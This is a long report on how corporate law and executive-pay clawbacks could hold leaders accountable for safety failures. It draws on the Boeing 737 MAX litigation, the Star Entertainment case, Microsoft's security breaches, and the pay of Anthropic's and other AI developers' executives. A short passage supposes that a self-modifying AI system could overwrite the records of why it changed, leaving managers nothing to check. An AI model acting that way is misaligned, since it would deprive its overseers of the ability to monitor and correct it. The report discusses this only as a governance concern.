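Prosecutors using the Park doctrine do not have to show that an executive knew of a violation. Delaware company law, which governs most large US companies, protects directors much more, because shareholders who sue them for failing to oversee a company must show bad faith. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a Delaware judge had to decide whether directors could have acted in bad faith over a danger that managers had not reported to them.

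### The oversight duty

Delaware directors have an oversight duty. They must try to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must not ignore its warnings. Three cases shaped the duty:

- In *Caremark* (1996), which gave the duty its usual name, a judge recognised that directors could be liable for failing to monitor a company. He thought it might be the hardest claim to win in company law.
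- In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed two ways to breach the duty. Directors can utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases they must have known that they were not doing their duty.
- *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an ice cream maker that sold products contaminated with listeria. Three customers died. The court held that directors must be more rigorous about a "mission critical" risk, and that following food safety regulations did not prove that the board had a monitoring system of its own.

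This standard is knowledge-based, but it concerns what directors knew about their own conduct. They can be liable without knowing that a product was dangerous if they knew they were making no effort to oversee its safety. Carelessness alone is not enough, and company charters can protect directors from liability for it. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about overseeing self-improving AI, explains that this protection does not cover a bad-faith failure of oversight.

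### What Boeing's directors did not hear

Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The aircraft's larger engines tended to tilt its nose up, so engineers added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which birds, lightning or freezing weather could disrupt. Boeing found that a false activation could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would react within four. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

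Pension funds that owned Boeing shares sued the directors and senior officers on the company's behalf. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) refused to dismiss the main claims against the directors. At that stage a judge has to accept detailed allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that the directors had broken the law. But the funds had obtained more than 630,000 pages of Boeing's records before they sued, and based much of their account on them.

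Zurn found the allegations remarkably similar to those in the ice cream case:

| What the court considered in *Marchand* | What the funds alleged at Boeing |
|---|---|
| Did a board committee oversee safety? | No committee did until April 2019, after both crashes |
| Did managers have to report on safety regularly? | No. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, chose what to send |
| Did the board discuss safety regularly? | No. It often met without mentioning safety at all |
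| Did managers keep warnings from the board? | Yes. They included employees' complaints and the ten-second analysis |
| Did the board hear only good news? | Yes. Muilenburg repeatedly assured directors that the aircraft was safe |

One complaint came from a manager at the 737 factory, who wrote in 2018 that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. Boeing's internal body for reviewing safety concerns had no link to the board.

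The directors replied that they had monitored the Federal Aviation Administration as it certified the aircraft. Zurn answered that they had followed certification to learn when Boeing could start selling, not whether passengers would be safe. Directors of AI companies might likewise treat a passed external test as proof that they had overseen safety.

### Between the two crashes

The first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, killed 189 people on October 29, 2018. The FAA then estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed it, and Boeing's own assessment agreed. The board did not hear about these risks from managers. According to the funds, this is what happened instead:

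- On November 5 Muilenburg sent the directors a half-page email saying that the aircraft was safe. It did not mention MCAS.
- On November 13, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software, he told them the claim was "categorically false".
- On November 23 the directors held their first call about the crash. Attendance was optional, and nobody took minutes.
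- In mid-December the board met for two days. It set aside five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash, and five for a list of eight items that included delays in delivering the aircraft.
- In late February 2019 the board decided to delay any investigation of its own, in most circumstances until regulators had finished theirs.

Two weeks later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

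The funds argued that the directors had also breached the duty in the second way, by ignoring a warning. Zurn agreed that the funds had a case, because the directors did not need an internal reporting system to learn about a widely reported crash. She wrote that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response fell short. "Should have been aware" describes constructive knowledge, which is less than *Stone v. Ritter* requires, so a trial might have depended on whether the funds could prove that the board was actually aware.

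### The directors' own messages

The most direct evidence of what the directors knew came from two of them. On March 15, 2019, five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins proposed to David Calhoun, the lead director, that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. Both had been directors of the medical device company Medtronic, where Collins recalled that board meetings began with product safety, before any discussion of money.

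Zurn took this to confirm that the directors knew what Boeing's board lacked. She also cited newspaper interviews in which Calhoun falsely claimed that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. He could hardly have invented these steps without knowing that a diligent board would have taken them.

The messages are weaker proof than the ruling suggests. Collins wrote after both crashes, and people can see a failing in hindsight that they missed at the time. He also told Calhoun that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. The Medtronic experience shows that both men had seen a better system years earlier, but not that they had noticed its absence at Boeing.

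Relying on such messages could also discourage directors of an AI company from putting safety worries in writing, since the Boeing director who asked for more attention to safety supplied evidence against the whole board. A clawback could avoid this problem if it depended on whether a reporting system existed, which anyone can check from committee charters and meeting agendas.

### The settlement and who paid it

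Less than two months after the ruling, the two sides agreed to settle for $237.5 million. Directors' and officers' insurance was to fund all of it, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021), and Boeing confirmed in a notice to shareholders that the defendants' insurers would pay. Neither Boeing nor the directors admitted wrongdoing, according to AP's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021).

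The court approved the deal after a hearing in February 2022. Lieff Cabraser, one of the funds' law firms, calls it the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in a Delaware court. It equaled about 1% of the crashes' cost to Boeing, which the company put at more than $22.5 billion in 2020. The directors paid none of the settlement themselves. An AI developer that wanted its leaders to pay a safety clawback out of their own pockets would need to ban company-paid insurance, as the SEC's accounting rule does.

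### What Muilenburg kept

The board removed Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019, but in early November Calhoun was still saying publicly that Muilenburg had done everything right. On December 22, after the FAA had reprimanded Muilenburg, the board voted him out as chief executive. It did not dismiss him for cause, and described his departure first as a resignation and later as a retirement. He therefore kept unvested share awards that the funds valued at about $38.6 million. Michael Luttig, the former general counsel, also kept his.

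The funds alleged that the directors had bought Muilenburg's silence about how little they had overseen safety. Zurn dismissed this claim because the funds had no specific facts suggesting that Muilenburg planned to blame the board. To prove that the awards wasted Boeing's money, the funds would have had to show a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could have accepted it. Zurn thought the directors could reasonably have wanted to spare Boeing more bad publicity.

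Wells Fargo's board, by contrast, found cause to dismiss Carrie Tolstedt and cancelled her awards. Letting Muilenburg leave quietly may have suited Boeing's directors as much as blaming Tolstedt suited Wells Fargo's. Delaware courts will rarely overrule either choice, so a company that wants to guarantee pay cuts after a safety failure has to make them mandatory in its pay terms.

Muilenburg might have kept his awards even under a knowledge-based clause. After the first crash, he warned a colleague that changes to the flight manual could hold up deliveries. Early in 2019 he learned of messages in which a Boeing pilot admitted he had unknowingly lied to regulators about MCAS, and Boeing did not give the messages to the FAA until October. But he could have argued that he believed his own assurances. A role-based clause would have been easier to apply, because keeping the board informed was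 part of his job.

The funds' other claims against Boeing's officers failed on procedural grounds. Shareholders can sue on a company's behalf only if the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue, and the funds had not explained why Boeing's directors could not do so in the officers' case. It was also disputed whether officers had an oversight duty at all, but in 2023 the same court held in a case about McDonald's that they do, within their own areas of responsibility.

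### Star Entertainment: executives liable, directors cleared

An Australian court reached almost the opposite result in March 2026. Star Entertainment, a casino operator, did business with Suncity, which brought high-spending gamblers to Star's casinos and reportedly had criminal links. Star also let customers gamble with Chinese bank cards, which the card company prohibited, and misled its bank about it.

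The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) sued 11 directors and officers under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act. The section requires the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same post and circumstances, so ASIC did not have to prove bad faith. The outcomes come from ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) and ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), and from the penalty ruling by Justice Michael Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*:

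| Defendant | Result | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Liable after trial | A$700,000 | Six years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | Liable after trial | A$400,000 | Seven years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | Admitted breaches | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | Admitted breaches | A$60,000 | Nine months |
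| Seven non-executive directors | Cleared | None | None |

Bekier and Martin appealed in July. ASIC did not appeal against the decision to clear the directors.

Both executives had failed to pass serious warnings to the board. Martin first argued that her several posts carried separate duties, but withdrew the argument. Telling the chief executive about the risks was not enough, because she also reported directly to the chairman. Bekier relied on the business judgment rule, which protects honest and informed business decisions. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, this defence failed because the rule protects only people who have made a decision, and he had testified that he did not consider the matter.

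The non-executive directors could rely on managers without checking unless they knew, or should have known, of facts that would have made a careful director suspicious. The court found that the information they had did not oblige them to ask more, so they benefited from what they had not been told. But it rejected their argument that nobody could be expected to read such long board papers in full, so they could not have used the papers' length to excuse missing a warning in them.

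The result also depended on how ASIC framed its case. Hanrahan (2026) explains in *ASIC and The Star* that ASIC had to show that a reasonable director who knew what these directors knew would have taken the steps it listed. The court thought some of those steps, such as ending Star's arrangements with companies like Suncity, were more drastic than the facts justified at the time. Lee later stressed that clearing the directors was not an endorsement of the board, and criticised their passive approach to obvious risks.

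So managers' silence helped Star's directors but counted against Boeing's, even though the Australian standard is easier to breach. Boeing's shareholders complained that there was no reporting system, while ASIC complained that Star's directors had not acted on particular facts. Boeing's directors had also seen a crash make headlines. They settled before trial, so nobody knows whether they would have lost.

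The Star case suggests a fairly simple trigger for cutting pay. An AI developer could reduce an executive's award if she failed to pass a serious safety warning to the board, whether or not an accident followed.

### AI as a "mission critical" risk

Safety seems as central to an AI developer as it was to Boeing. Stanford Law School applies the oversight duty to companies that depend on AI systems that can change their own code or training with little human review. It argues that these systems' safety and controllability are plausibly "mission critical", though no court has yet said so.

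The main obstacle is that *Marchand* and Boeing involved physical danger and close regulation. Delaware courts have been more lenient about software. They dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software updates hackers had used to break into customers' networks, because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith. Directors are generally not liable for misjudging a business risk if they did not ignore warnings or break the law.

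California's SB 53 weakens that defence for the largest AI developers, which must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. A board that ignored these duties would be neglecting legal compliance as well as a business risk.

Opaque AI systems make the oversight duty harder to enforce. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, points out that managers may struggle to recognise warning signs in AI, and that courts will find it harder to blame them for harm that was difficult to foresee. At Boeing, an engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and that question had a definite answer. When an AI system behaves strangely in a test, even its developers may not know whether they have seen a harmless error or a dangerous tendency. An executive who saw the result could truthfully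 say she had not understood it as a warning.

A self-modifying system can also overwrite the records that show why it changed, leaving managers with nothing to check or report. But Stanford Law School regards this lack of records as a choice by the company, which may have skipped detailed logging to save money. If directors were told that a design would make a system impossible to monitor and approved it without adequate controls, the system's opacity would be evidence of bad faith rather than an excuse.

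### Published harms as warnings

Petrin, who would eventually like managers to face less personal liability, also responds to the problem of opacity by arguing that managers are on notice of harms that have already led to successful lawsuits, even if they could not have foreseen the first case. After a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the companies' boards would do with that finding.

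A lawsuit or published incident usually reveals a type of harm rather than the flaw in a particular system, so it would prove little under a clawback that required knowledge of the flaw. It is better evidence under the oversight duty, because directors who have read about a harm at a rival can hardly claim they did not know they needed reports on it. Board committees, like those in the White House accord of September 2026, would make someone responsible for requesting those reports.

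The reply is weaker when a lawsuit has only been filed, since managers can dismiss the allegations as false. Muilenburg dismissed the *Wall Street Journal*'s report in this way. Boeing's directors accepted his denial without asking for evidence, and Zurn counted that against them.

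## Microsoft and voluntary pay cuts after security failures

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board in 2024 to pay him less after foreign hackers had broken into the company's systems twice in a year. The request cost him about $5.5 million, but his total pay still rose by 63%.

### The breaches and the federal review

In the summer of 2023, hackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They reached the accounts of around 25 organisations, according to the BBC's *Microsoft boss gets 63% pay rise despite asking for reduction*, and stole about 60,000 emails from the US State Department, according to CIO Dive. Microsoft traced the attack to China, a claim the Chinese embassy in London dismissed as "disinformation". At the start of 2024, Russian hackers got into the accounts of Microsoft's leaders (Fortune, 2024).

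*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the federal Cyber Safety Review Board, examines the first breach. In a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), the board blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and called the company's security culture inadequate. It thought Microsoft had, over time, given too little priority to security spending and risk management. These criticisms concern how Microsoft was run, and running the company is a chief executive's job whether or not he knew about a particular weakness.

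In May 2024 Microsoft announced that security now came before everything else. In June it said that bonuses, including those of its top leaders, would depend partly on each person's work to improve security, according to Neowin's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella got a big pay boost in 2024*. Security also counts towards the pay of ordinary employees.

### Nadella's smaller bonus

On the usual measures, Nadella was due a cash bonus of more than $10 million for Microsoft's 2024 fiscal year, which ended on June 30. He asked the board to depart from those measures, and it paid him $5.2 million. The board's pay committee wrote, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that he wanted the bonus to reflect his "personal accountability for the focus and speed required" to improve security. He agreed with the committee that the company's performance had otherwise been extremely strong.

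His total pay of $79.1 million would have been $5.5 million higher without the cut, according to NBC Los Angeles. He therefore gave up about half of his bonus, but a much smaller share of his total pay:

$5.5 million ÷ ($79.1 million + $5.5 million) ≈ 6.5%

Most of the rest was stock, which the request did not affect. The figures for the two later years come from the German article *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf* and from Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*:

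| Fiscal year | Stock awards | Cash bonus | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $71.2 million | $5.2 million | $79.1 million |
| 2025 | $84.2 million | $9.56 million | $96.5 million |
| 2026 | $77.5 million | $10.3 million | $90.6 million |

Microsoft paid Nadella less for the year that had ended. This was not a clawback, because he returned no money, or malus, because the committee had not yet awarded the bonus when he asked for less. His request did not affect his pay for earlier years, although the decisions that the panel criticised had presumably been made over several years.

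The voluntary pay cut was much easier than a clawback would have been, because nobody had to prove what Nadella knew and he did not have to reclaim tax on money he had already received. He accepted a loss because of his position, without admitting that he had known about the weaknesses, so the result resembles what a role-based standard might have produced.

But the cut depended on his volunteering. The formula would have paid him in full for the year in which a federal panel said his company's security culture needed an overhaul. A chief executive who disagreed with the panel, or who was about to leave, could have said nothing and accepted the full bonus. The committee might have cut it anyway, but the record of Wells Fargo's pay committee before 2016 is a reason to doubt that boards do this readily.

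### Security in the bonus formula

Microsoft made security a formal factor in executive pay in fiscal 2025, GeekWire reported. Financial results determined 70% of Nadella's cash bonus, and the board's assessment of his "operational performance" determined the other 30%. For the other top executives, the split was 50/50. According to Fintool, a site that compiles company filings, the operational part had three categories: security; product, customers and stakeholders; and culture.

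In its 2025 proxy statement, Microsoft gave Nadella 117% of target for the financial part and 151.67% for the operational part. His target bonus works out at $7.5 million, so the two parts were worth:

Financial: $7.5 million × 0.70 × 1.17 ≈ $6.14 million

Operational: $7.5 million × 0.30 × 1.5167 ≈ $3.41 million

If the three operational categories counted equally, security accounted for about $1.1 million, or a little over 1% of his total pay. Even if the board had given him nothing for the operational part, he would have lost $3.4 million, less than he gave up voluntarily the year before. The new formula is therefore a weaker penalty than the pay cut he had requested, unless the board departs from the formula after a serious breach.

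Nadella's stock awards are far larger, and security is not one of their measures. The 2025 awards depended on Microsoft's cloud, consumer and Xbox businesses, with an adjustment for how its shares performed against the S&P 500. A bad breach could reduce the awards indirectly by driving away cloud customers, but after the 2023 breach, cloud revenue still rose by 23% in fiscal 2025.

When scoring Nadella on security, the board focused on his part in the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's programme for improving its defences. Rewarding the work makes some sense, because whether a company suffers a breach depends partly on luck. But the board has to judge how good the work was, and it had told shareholders in the same document that security was Nadella's top priority. An AI developer that paid its leaders for running a safety programme would have the same difficulty. Having outside testers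 score the programme, rather than the board, could help.

Microsoft filed its latest proxy statement on October 21, 2026, and shareholders are due to vote on Nadella's pay on December 8. His total pay fell by about 6%, but only because his stock awards were smaller. His cash bonus rose to $10.3 million, close to what he would have received in 2024 without the cut. It would have been higher if Xbox content revenue had not fallen by 5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. Poor game sales reduce the bonus through a formula, but under the 2025 criteria a security failure reduced it only if the directors chose to give a lower score.

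### What other companies' policies cover

Many large companies have given their boards wider powers than the SEC's rule on accounting errors requires. In FW Cook's *Clawback Policies*, a firm that advises companies on executive pay reports that 80% of the large companies it surveyed had a broader clawback. Those companies had extended the rule in several ways:

| What the broader policies include | Share of companies with a broader policy |
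|---|---|
| More people than the SEC requires | 66% |
| Discretionary cash or time-vested equity | 67% |
| Fraud or misconduct as a trigger | 64% |
| Reputational, financial or other harm as a trigger | 31% |
| Breach of company policy or the code of conduct as a trigger | 25% |

Only 80% of the companies surveyed had a broader policy, so about a quarter of all those surveyed could recover pay because of reputational or similar harm. The sample was small. The figures on who was covered come from 36 companies, and if the 31% figure does too, it represents about 11 companies.

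Of those 36, 44% covered senior management or a broad group of executives, and 22% covered everyone in an incentive plan. Another 19% covered only executive officers, and 8% left the choice to the pay committee. At an AI developer, a policy limited to executive officers might not cover the head of a research team who approved a faulty release.

FW Cook does not list safety as a separate trigger. A company would have to treat a safety failure as misconduct or as some kind of harm, and a near miss might be neither. Erin Bass-Goldberg, a managing director at the firm, says these policies are meant to hold "bad actors" accountable, which may explain why misconduct clauses are twice as common as harm clauses.

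Matt Lum, also of FW Cook, suggests that boards test a policy by applying it to past events, and the Microsoft breach is a useful one. A misconduct clause would probably have recovered nothing from Nadella, because the federal panel criticised errors and priorities rather than wrongdoing by him. A clause covering reputational harm could have applied if it did not also require personal fault.

According to MBS Financial's *Shareholder Attempts to Add Clawback Provisions Fail* (2022), union pension funds led a series of shareholder proposals for broader policies, and the two best-known, at Google's parent company Alphabet and the drug maker Mylan, both failed. MBS Financial gives no vote counts, but it attributes the defeats to pay committees, which said that dealing with executives' wrongdoing was their responsibility and advised shareholders to vote against them. Alphabet's founders also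 hold shares with extra votes, so the result there doesn't reliably show what its other investors wanted.

### Directors' pay after different kinds of failure

Boards sometimes cut their own pay after a failure, depending on what went wrong. Dasgupta, Shao and Xia (2026), in *Paying for Failure*, studied US listed companies from 2000 to 2021. They compared changes in directors' pay at companies that had a failure with changes at companies in the same industry that did not. Because the failures happened in different years, they made a separate comparison for each group of failures and combined the results.

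| Type of failure | What happened to directors' pay |
|---|---|
| Major environmental violation or product recall | Average pay of non-executive directors fell by about 14% to 15% |
| Financial misstatement | Pay fell only for members of the audit committee and the nominating and governance committee |
| Cybersecurity breach | No systematic change |

The researchers explain the pattern by who seems responsible. When many people contributed to a failure and nobody can tell how much each is to blame, the whole board takes a pay cut. When accounts are false, responsibility seems to lie with the committees that oversee accounting and governance, and their members also became more likely to lose their seats. Investors and boards tend to blame a cyber breach on outside attackers or technical staff, so the directors lose nothing.

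Microsoft fits this pattern, although the federal panel had blamed the company itself. In December 2024, eight months after the panel's criticism became public, Microsoft raised its outside directors' annual stock award from $235,000 to $250,000. It may have had good reasons, but the breaches did not prevent the increase. A 15% cut to their basic pay of $375,000 would instead have taken about $56,000 from each director.

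An AI company could use the same explanation to avoid pay cuts. If criminals trick a system into helping them, directors can blame the criminals, as boards do after a hack. If the system causes harm during ordinary use, the case looks more like a product recall. Many incidents will combine the two, because weak safeguards let the criminals succeed. A company could settle this in advance by writing a trigger that covers harm from foreseeable misuse.

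Dasgupta and colleagues also found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals after cutting directors' pay for environmental violations. This is weak evidence that the cuts caused the improvement, because a company that has just broken environmental law also has regulators watching it. It is more persuasive that companies sharing a director with the violator also cut directors' pay and reduced their emissions, even when no regulator had acted against them. But a board worried enough to cut its own pay was probably also tightening its environmental controls, which could explain the lower emissions.

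### Bonuses for using AI

Few companies have put AI into their bonus plans, and most of those reward executives for using more of it. Haggerty, in *AI in Incentive Plans*, describes a review by Pearl Meyer, another pay consultancy, of about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026. It found that 58 companies, about 2%, included AI in executives' incentives. Of those 58, 12% had an explicit AI measure, 60% included AI in a broader goal such as modernising the business, and 28% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

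One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance measure with one for AI adoption, worth about 5% of the annual bonus. A few exceptions come closer to safety. A financial firm has milestones for governing AI as well as deploying it, and another organisation assesses an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. These goals concern how a company uses AI, so a developer whose own systems might be dangerous would have to adapt them a lot.

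Haggerty warns that a bonus for deployment can reward a company for introducing tools that nobody uses. At an AI developer, such a bonus could reward a release before testing was complete. A clawback might not offset this incentive, since the executive would be sure of the bonus on release day and would lose it only if something later went wrong and the board chose to act. The developer could reduce the incentive by paying the bonus only after testing was complete and deferring part of it until the system had been in use for a few years.

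## Anthropic: what pay could be recovered from the leaders of an AI company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, paid its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $17.96 million for 2025. The SEC's mandatory clawback could not have reached any of it because, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, most of it was equity that Amodei earned by staying at the company.

### Amodei's 2025 pay, line by line

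According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the largest part of the package was a grant of restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met.

| Part of the 2025 package | Reported value | Conditions | Does Rule 10D-1 reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | None | No, it is fixed pay |
| 1,717,000 stock units | $9.26 million | He stays, and the registration of Anthropic's share sale takes effect | No, neither condition is a financial measure |
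| 992,500 options to buy shares at $2.38 | $4.03 million | Monthly vesting during 2025 | No, they are time-vested |
| Security and private flights | $2.85 million | None | No |
| Payment from a share buyback | $1.15 million | None reported | No |
| Retirement contribution and a valuation report | $14,625 | None | No |

The stock units look most like performance pay. Anthropic put the same registration condition on its 2026 awards and classes it as performance-based, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026). But the SEC's rule covers pay tied to measures such as revenue, profit and share price, not to going public. It also applies only to pay that executives receive while the company is listed, so it would not have covered a revenue bonus for 2025 either.

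The reported total greatly understates the value of the equity, because companies value awards as of the day they grant them. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price the 2025 equity was worth about $223 million:

Stock units: 1,717,000 × $83 ≈ $142.5 million

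Options: 992,500 × ($83 − $2.38) ≈ $80.0 million

Section 304 could apply to some of Amodei's equity, because it covers time-vested awards. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each founder has 639,500 stock units due to vest by late November, worth $53 million at $83 a share. If misconduct had made the accounts in the prospectus false, the SEC could probably seek Amodei's units. It could not seek the same number of units held by his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, because the section applies only to the chief executive and the chief financial officer.

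### Anthropic's clawback policy and severance terms

Anthropic has a clawback policy that, according to Financial Express, allows it to recover pay after a financial restatement. Yet Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models may take harmful actions. It also warns that it might be unable to insure against damages from a catastrophic incident, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that the company amended the prospectus on November 2 to add third-quarter results and most of the other missing financial figures.

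The severance terms could matter more than the clawback policy. In October the two Amodeis and Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, signed new agreements. If Anthropic dismisses either Amodei without cause, or one of them resigns for "good reason", the company owes two years' salary, which is $2.76 million at the present rate. It must also accelerate 12 months of vesting on time-vested equity. A year's vesting of the 2025 stock units alone is worth about $47.5 million at $83 a share, assuming equal quarterly instalments.

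Boeing's board let Dennis Muilenburg leave without finding cause, and he kept his awards. If Anthropic's board did the same after a safety failure, the company would also owe the executive severance. Severance agreements also often treat a pay cut as good reason to resign. A board that adopted a safety clawback would therefore need to ensure that using it did not entitle the executive to severance.

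### Who would enforce a voluntary clawback?

Anthropic's directors could adopt a broader policy, but outside shareholders could not make them. The seven founders control Founder LLC, which holds a special share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A majority of the founders decides how to cast that vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders could therefore defeat a shareholder proposal for a safety clawback even if every other investor supported it.

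However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all the members of the compensation committee are independent, and its chair is Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan is also one of the two directors on the safety and risk committee (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026).

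At Anthropic, the director in charge of pay also sits on the safety committee, so he should hear about safety problems directly. This could help avoid what happened at Wells Fargo, where the pay committee treated Carrie Tolstedt the same as her colleagues even though the chair of the risk committee believed she was misleading the board. But if Anthropic's safety committee missed a danger, the same director would be judging executives over a failure that he should perhaps have caught himself.

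The trust makes enforcement more plausible than at a company whose founder picks the whole board. According to the blog thezvi's reading of the prospectus, however, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors.

A voluntary policy would also have to name the people it covered. Of its seven founders, Anthropic counts only the two Amodeis as executive officers, so a policy limited to executive officers would miss the other five. Those five have titles such as chief science officer and chief compute officer and seem to have received the same equity as the Amodeis, but Anthropic does not list them in its pay tables.

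### Pay at SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, paid Elon Musk $54,080 for 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* (2026). It also granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards in the months before it went public in June 2026. Both awards depend on SpaceX reaching certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other also requires data centres in space.

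The SEC's rule counts share price as a financial measure, so it probably covers Musk's awards. That gives Musk more to lose under the rule than Amodei has. But awards tied to market value may give a chief executive more reason to release a profitable AI system early.

OpenAI may have had almost no pay to recover from its chief executive, Sam Altman. The tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit parent listed his pay as about $76,000 for 2023, and he told a Senate committee that year that he owned no equity in the company. A clawback has little effect on a chief executive whose rewards are influence, reputation and investments elsewhere.

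### Obstacles to recovering money already paid

If Anthropic adopted a safety clawback and its directors wanted to use it, California law could be the first problem, since the company is based in San Francisco. Section 221 of the state's Labor Code prohibits employers from taking back wages they have paid. Federal rules such as 10D-1 override conflicting state law, but a voluntary policy does not.

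Courts have allowed some recoveries. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a stockbroker who resigned before his restricted shares vested had not earned them, so the bank could keep them. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that stock options were not wages under section 221. IBM could therefore pursue the profits a former employee had made on his options before joining a competitor.

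Malus on unvested awards is therefore fairly safe in California. Clawback of a cash bonus or fully vested shares is riskier. The company could instead pay a bonus as an advance, which the executive earns only if no safety trigger occurs during the look-back period. A California appeals court accepted a similar arrangement for sales commissions in *Steinhebel v. Los Angeles Times* (2005), but treating a bonus as an advance for seven years would extend that reasoning much further. An executive who had her own lawyer during the negotiations could also agree to be bound by another state's law.

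The tax problem that Walker describes could be worse for stock units. Their value is taxed as ordinary income when the company delivers the shares, and the top federal and California rates together take more than half. If the share price then fell, the executive would have paid tax on the higher value. If she repaid the company, whether she got a tax refund could depend on the reason for the repayment.

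Executives can also sell shares soon after a listing. On November 27, eight days after Anthropic's listing, Rao sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. That was more than 100 times his reported pay for 2025, though some of the money may have gone to tax. The founders have to wait longer because an agreement made for the share offering restricts their sales for up to 365 days.

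The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The promise is not legally binding. Once a founder has given shares to a charity, Anthropic would probably have to recover their value from the founder rather than the charity. The donations should not prevent Anthropic from recovering one year's pay, because each founder has around 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at $83 each, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%.

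The pledge also raises the question of where recovered pay should go. If Anthropic took back shares that a founder planned to donate, it would move money from charity to its own shareholders. The policy could instead send recovered shares to victims or safety research, much as the Purdue executives' money went to a public fund.

A voluntary policy would also need its own ban on indemnity and company-paid insurance, because the SEC's ban covers only recoveries under Rule 10D-1. With tens of millions of dollars at stake, an executive might still invoke section 2802 of the California Labor Code, which requires employers to cover losses that employees necessarily incur in doing their jobs. It would be odd if that protected pay lost through the executive's own failure.

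Recovering pay is harder once the executive has left, because the company can no longer deduct money from future awards and may have to sue. A founder with billions of dollars can afford to fight the lawsuit for years.

### Holding stock back instead

Bhagat and Elson doubt that clawbacks work. They propose instead that companies pay incentive awards in shares and options that executives cannot sell or exercise until a few years after they leave. If a hidden problem comes to light during that time, the share price falls and the executives' awards lose value. Nobody has to prove what the executives knew or recover money they have spent.

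This works well for problems that hurt shareholders. But the share price does not measure harm to everyone else, and a near miss that stays secret would not affect it. Even a serious failure might cost an executive fairly little. If Anthropic's shares fell by 20% from the offering price, Amodei's 2025 stock units would lose $28.5 million in value, while cancelling them would cost him the full $142.5 million they were worth at that price.

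The proposal also gives an executive who suspects a flaw a reason to resign, since the waiting period starts only when she leaves. She might be able to sell before anyone else finds out. A longer waiting period would help, but executives who cannot spend or diversify their wealth for many years may demand higher pay.

A developer could combine the two approaches by holding shares for several years and cancelling them if a safety trigger occurs. In California, the award should state clearly that the executive has not earned the shares until the period ends. The founders' 365-day restriction only delays a sale, because they already own most of their shares.

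### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI used the threat of taking back equity for a different purpose. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing vested equity. The agreement also prohibited them from acknowledging that it existed.

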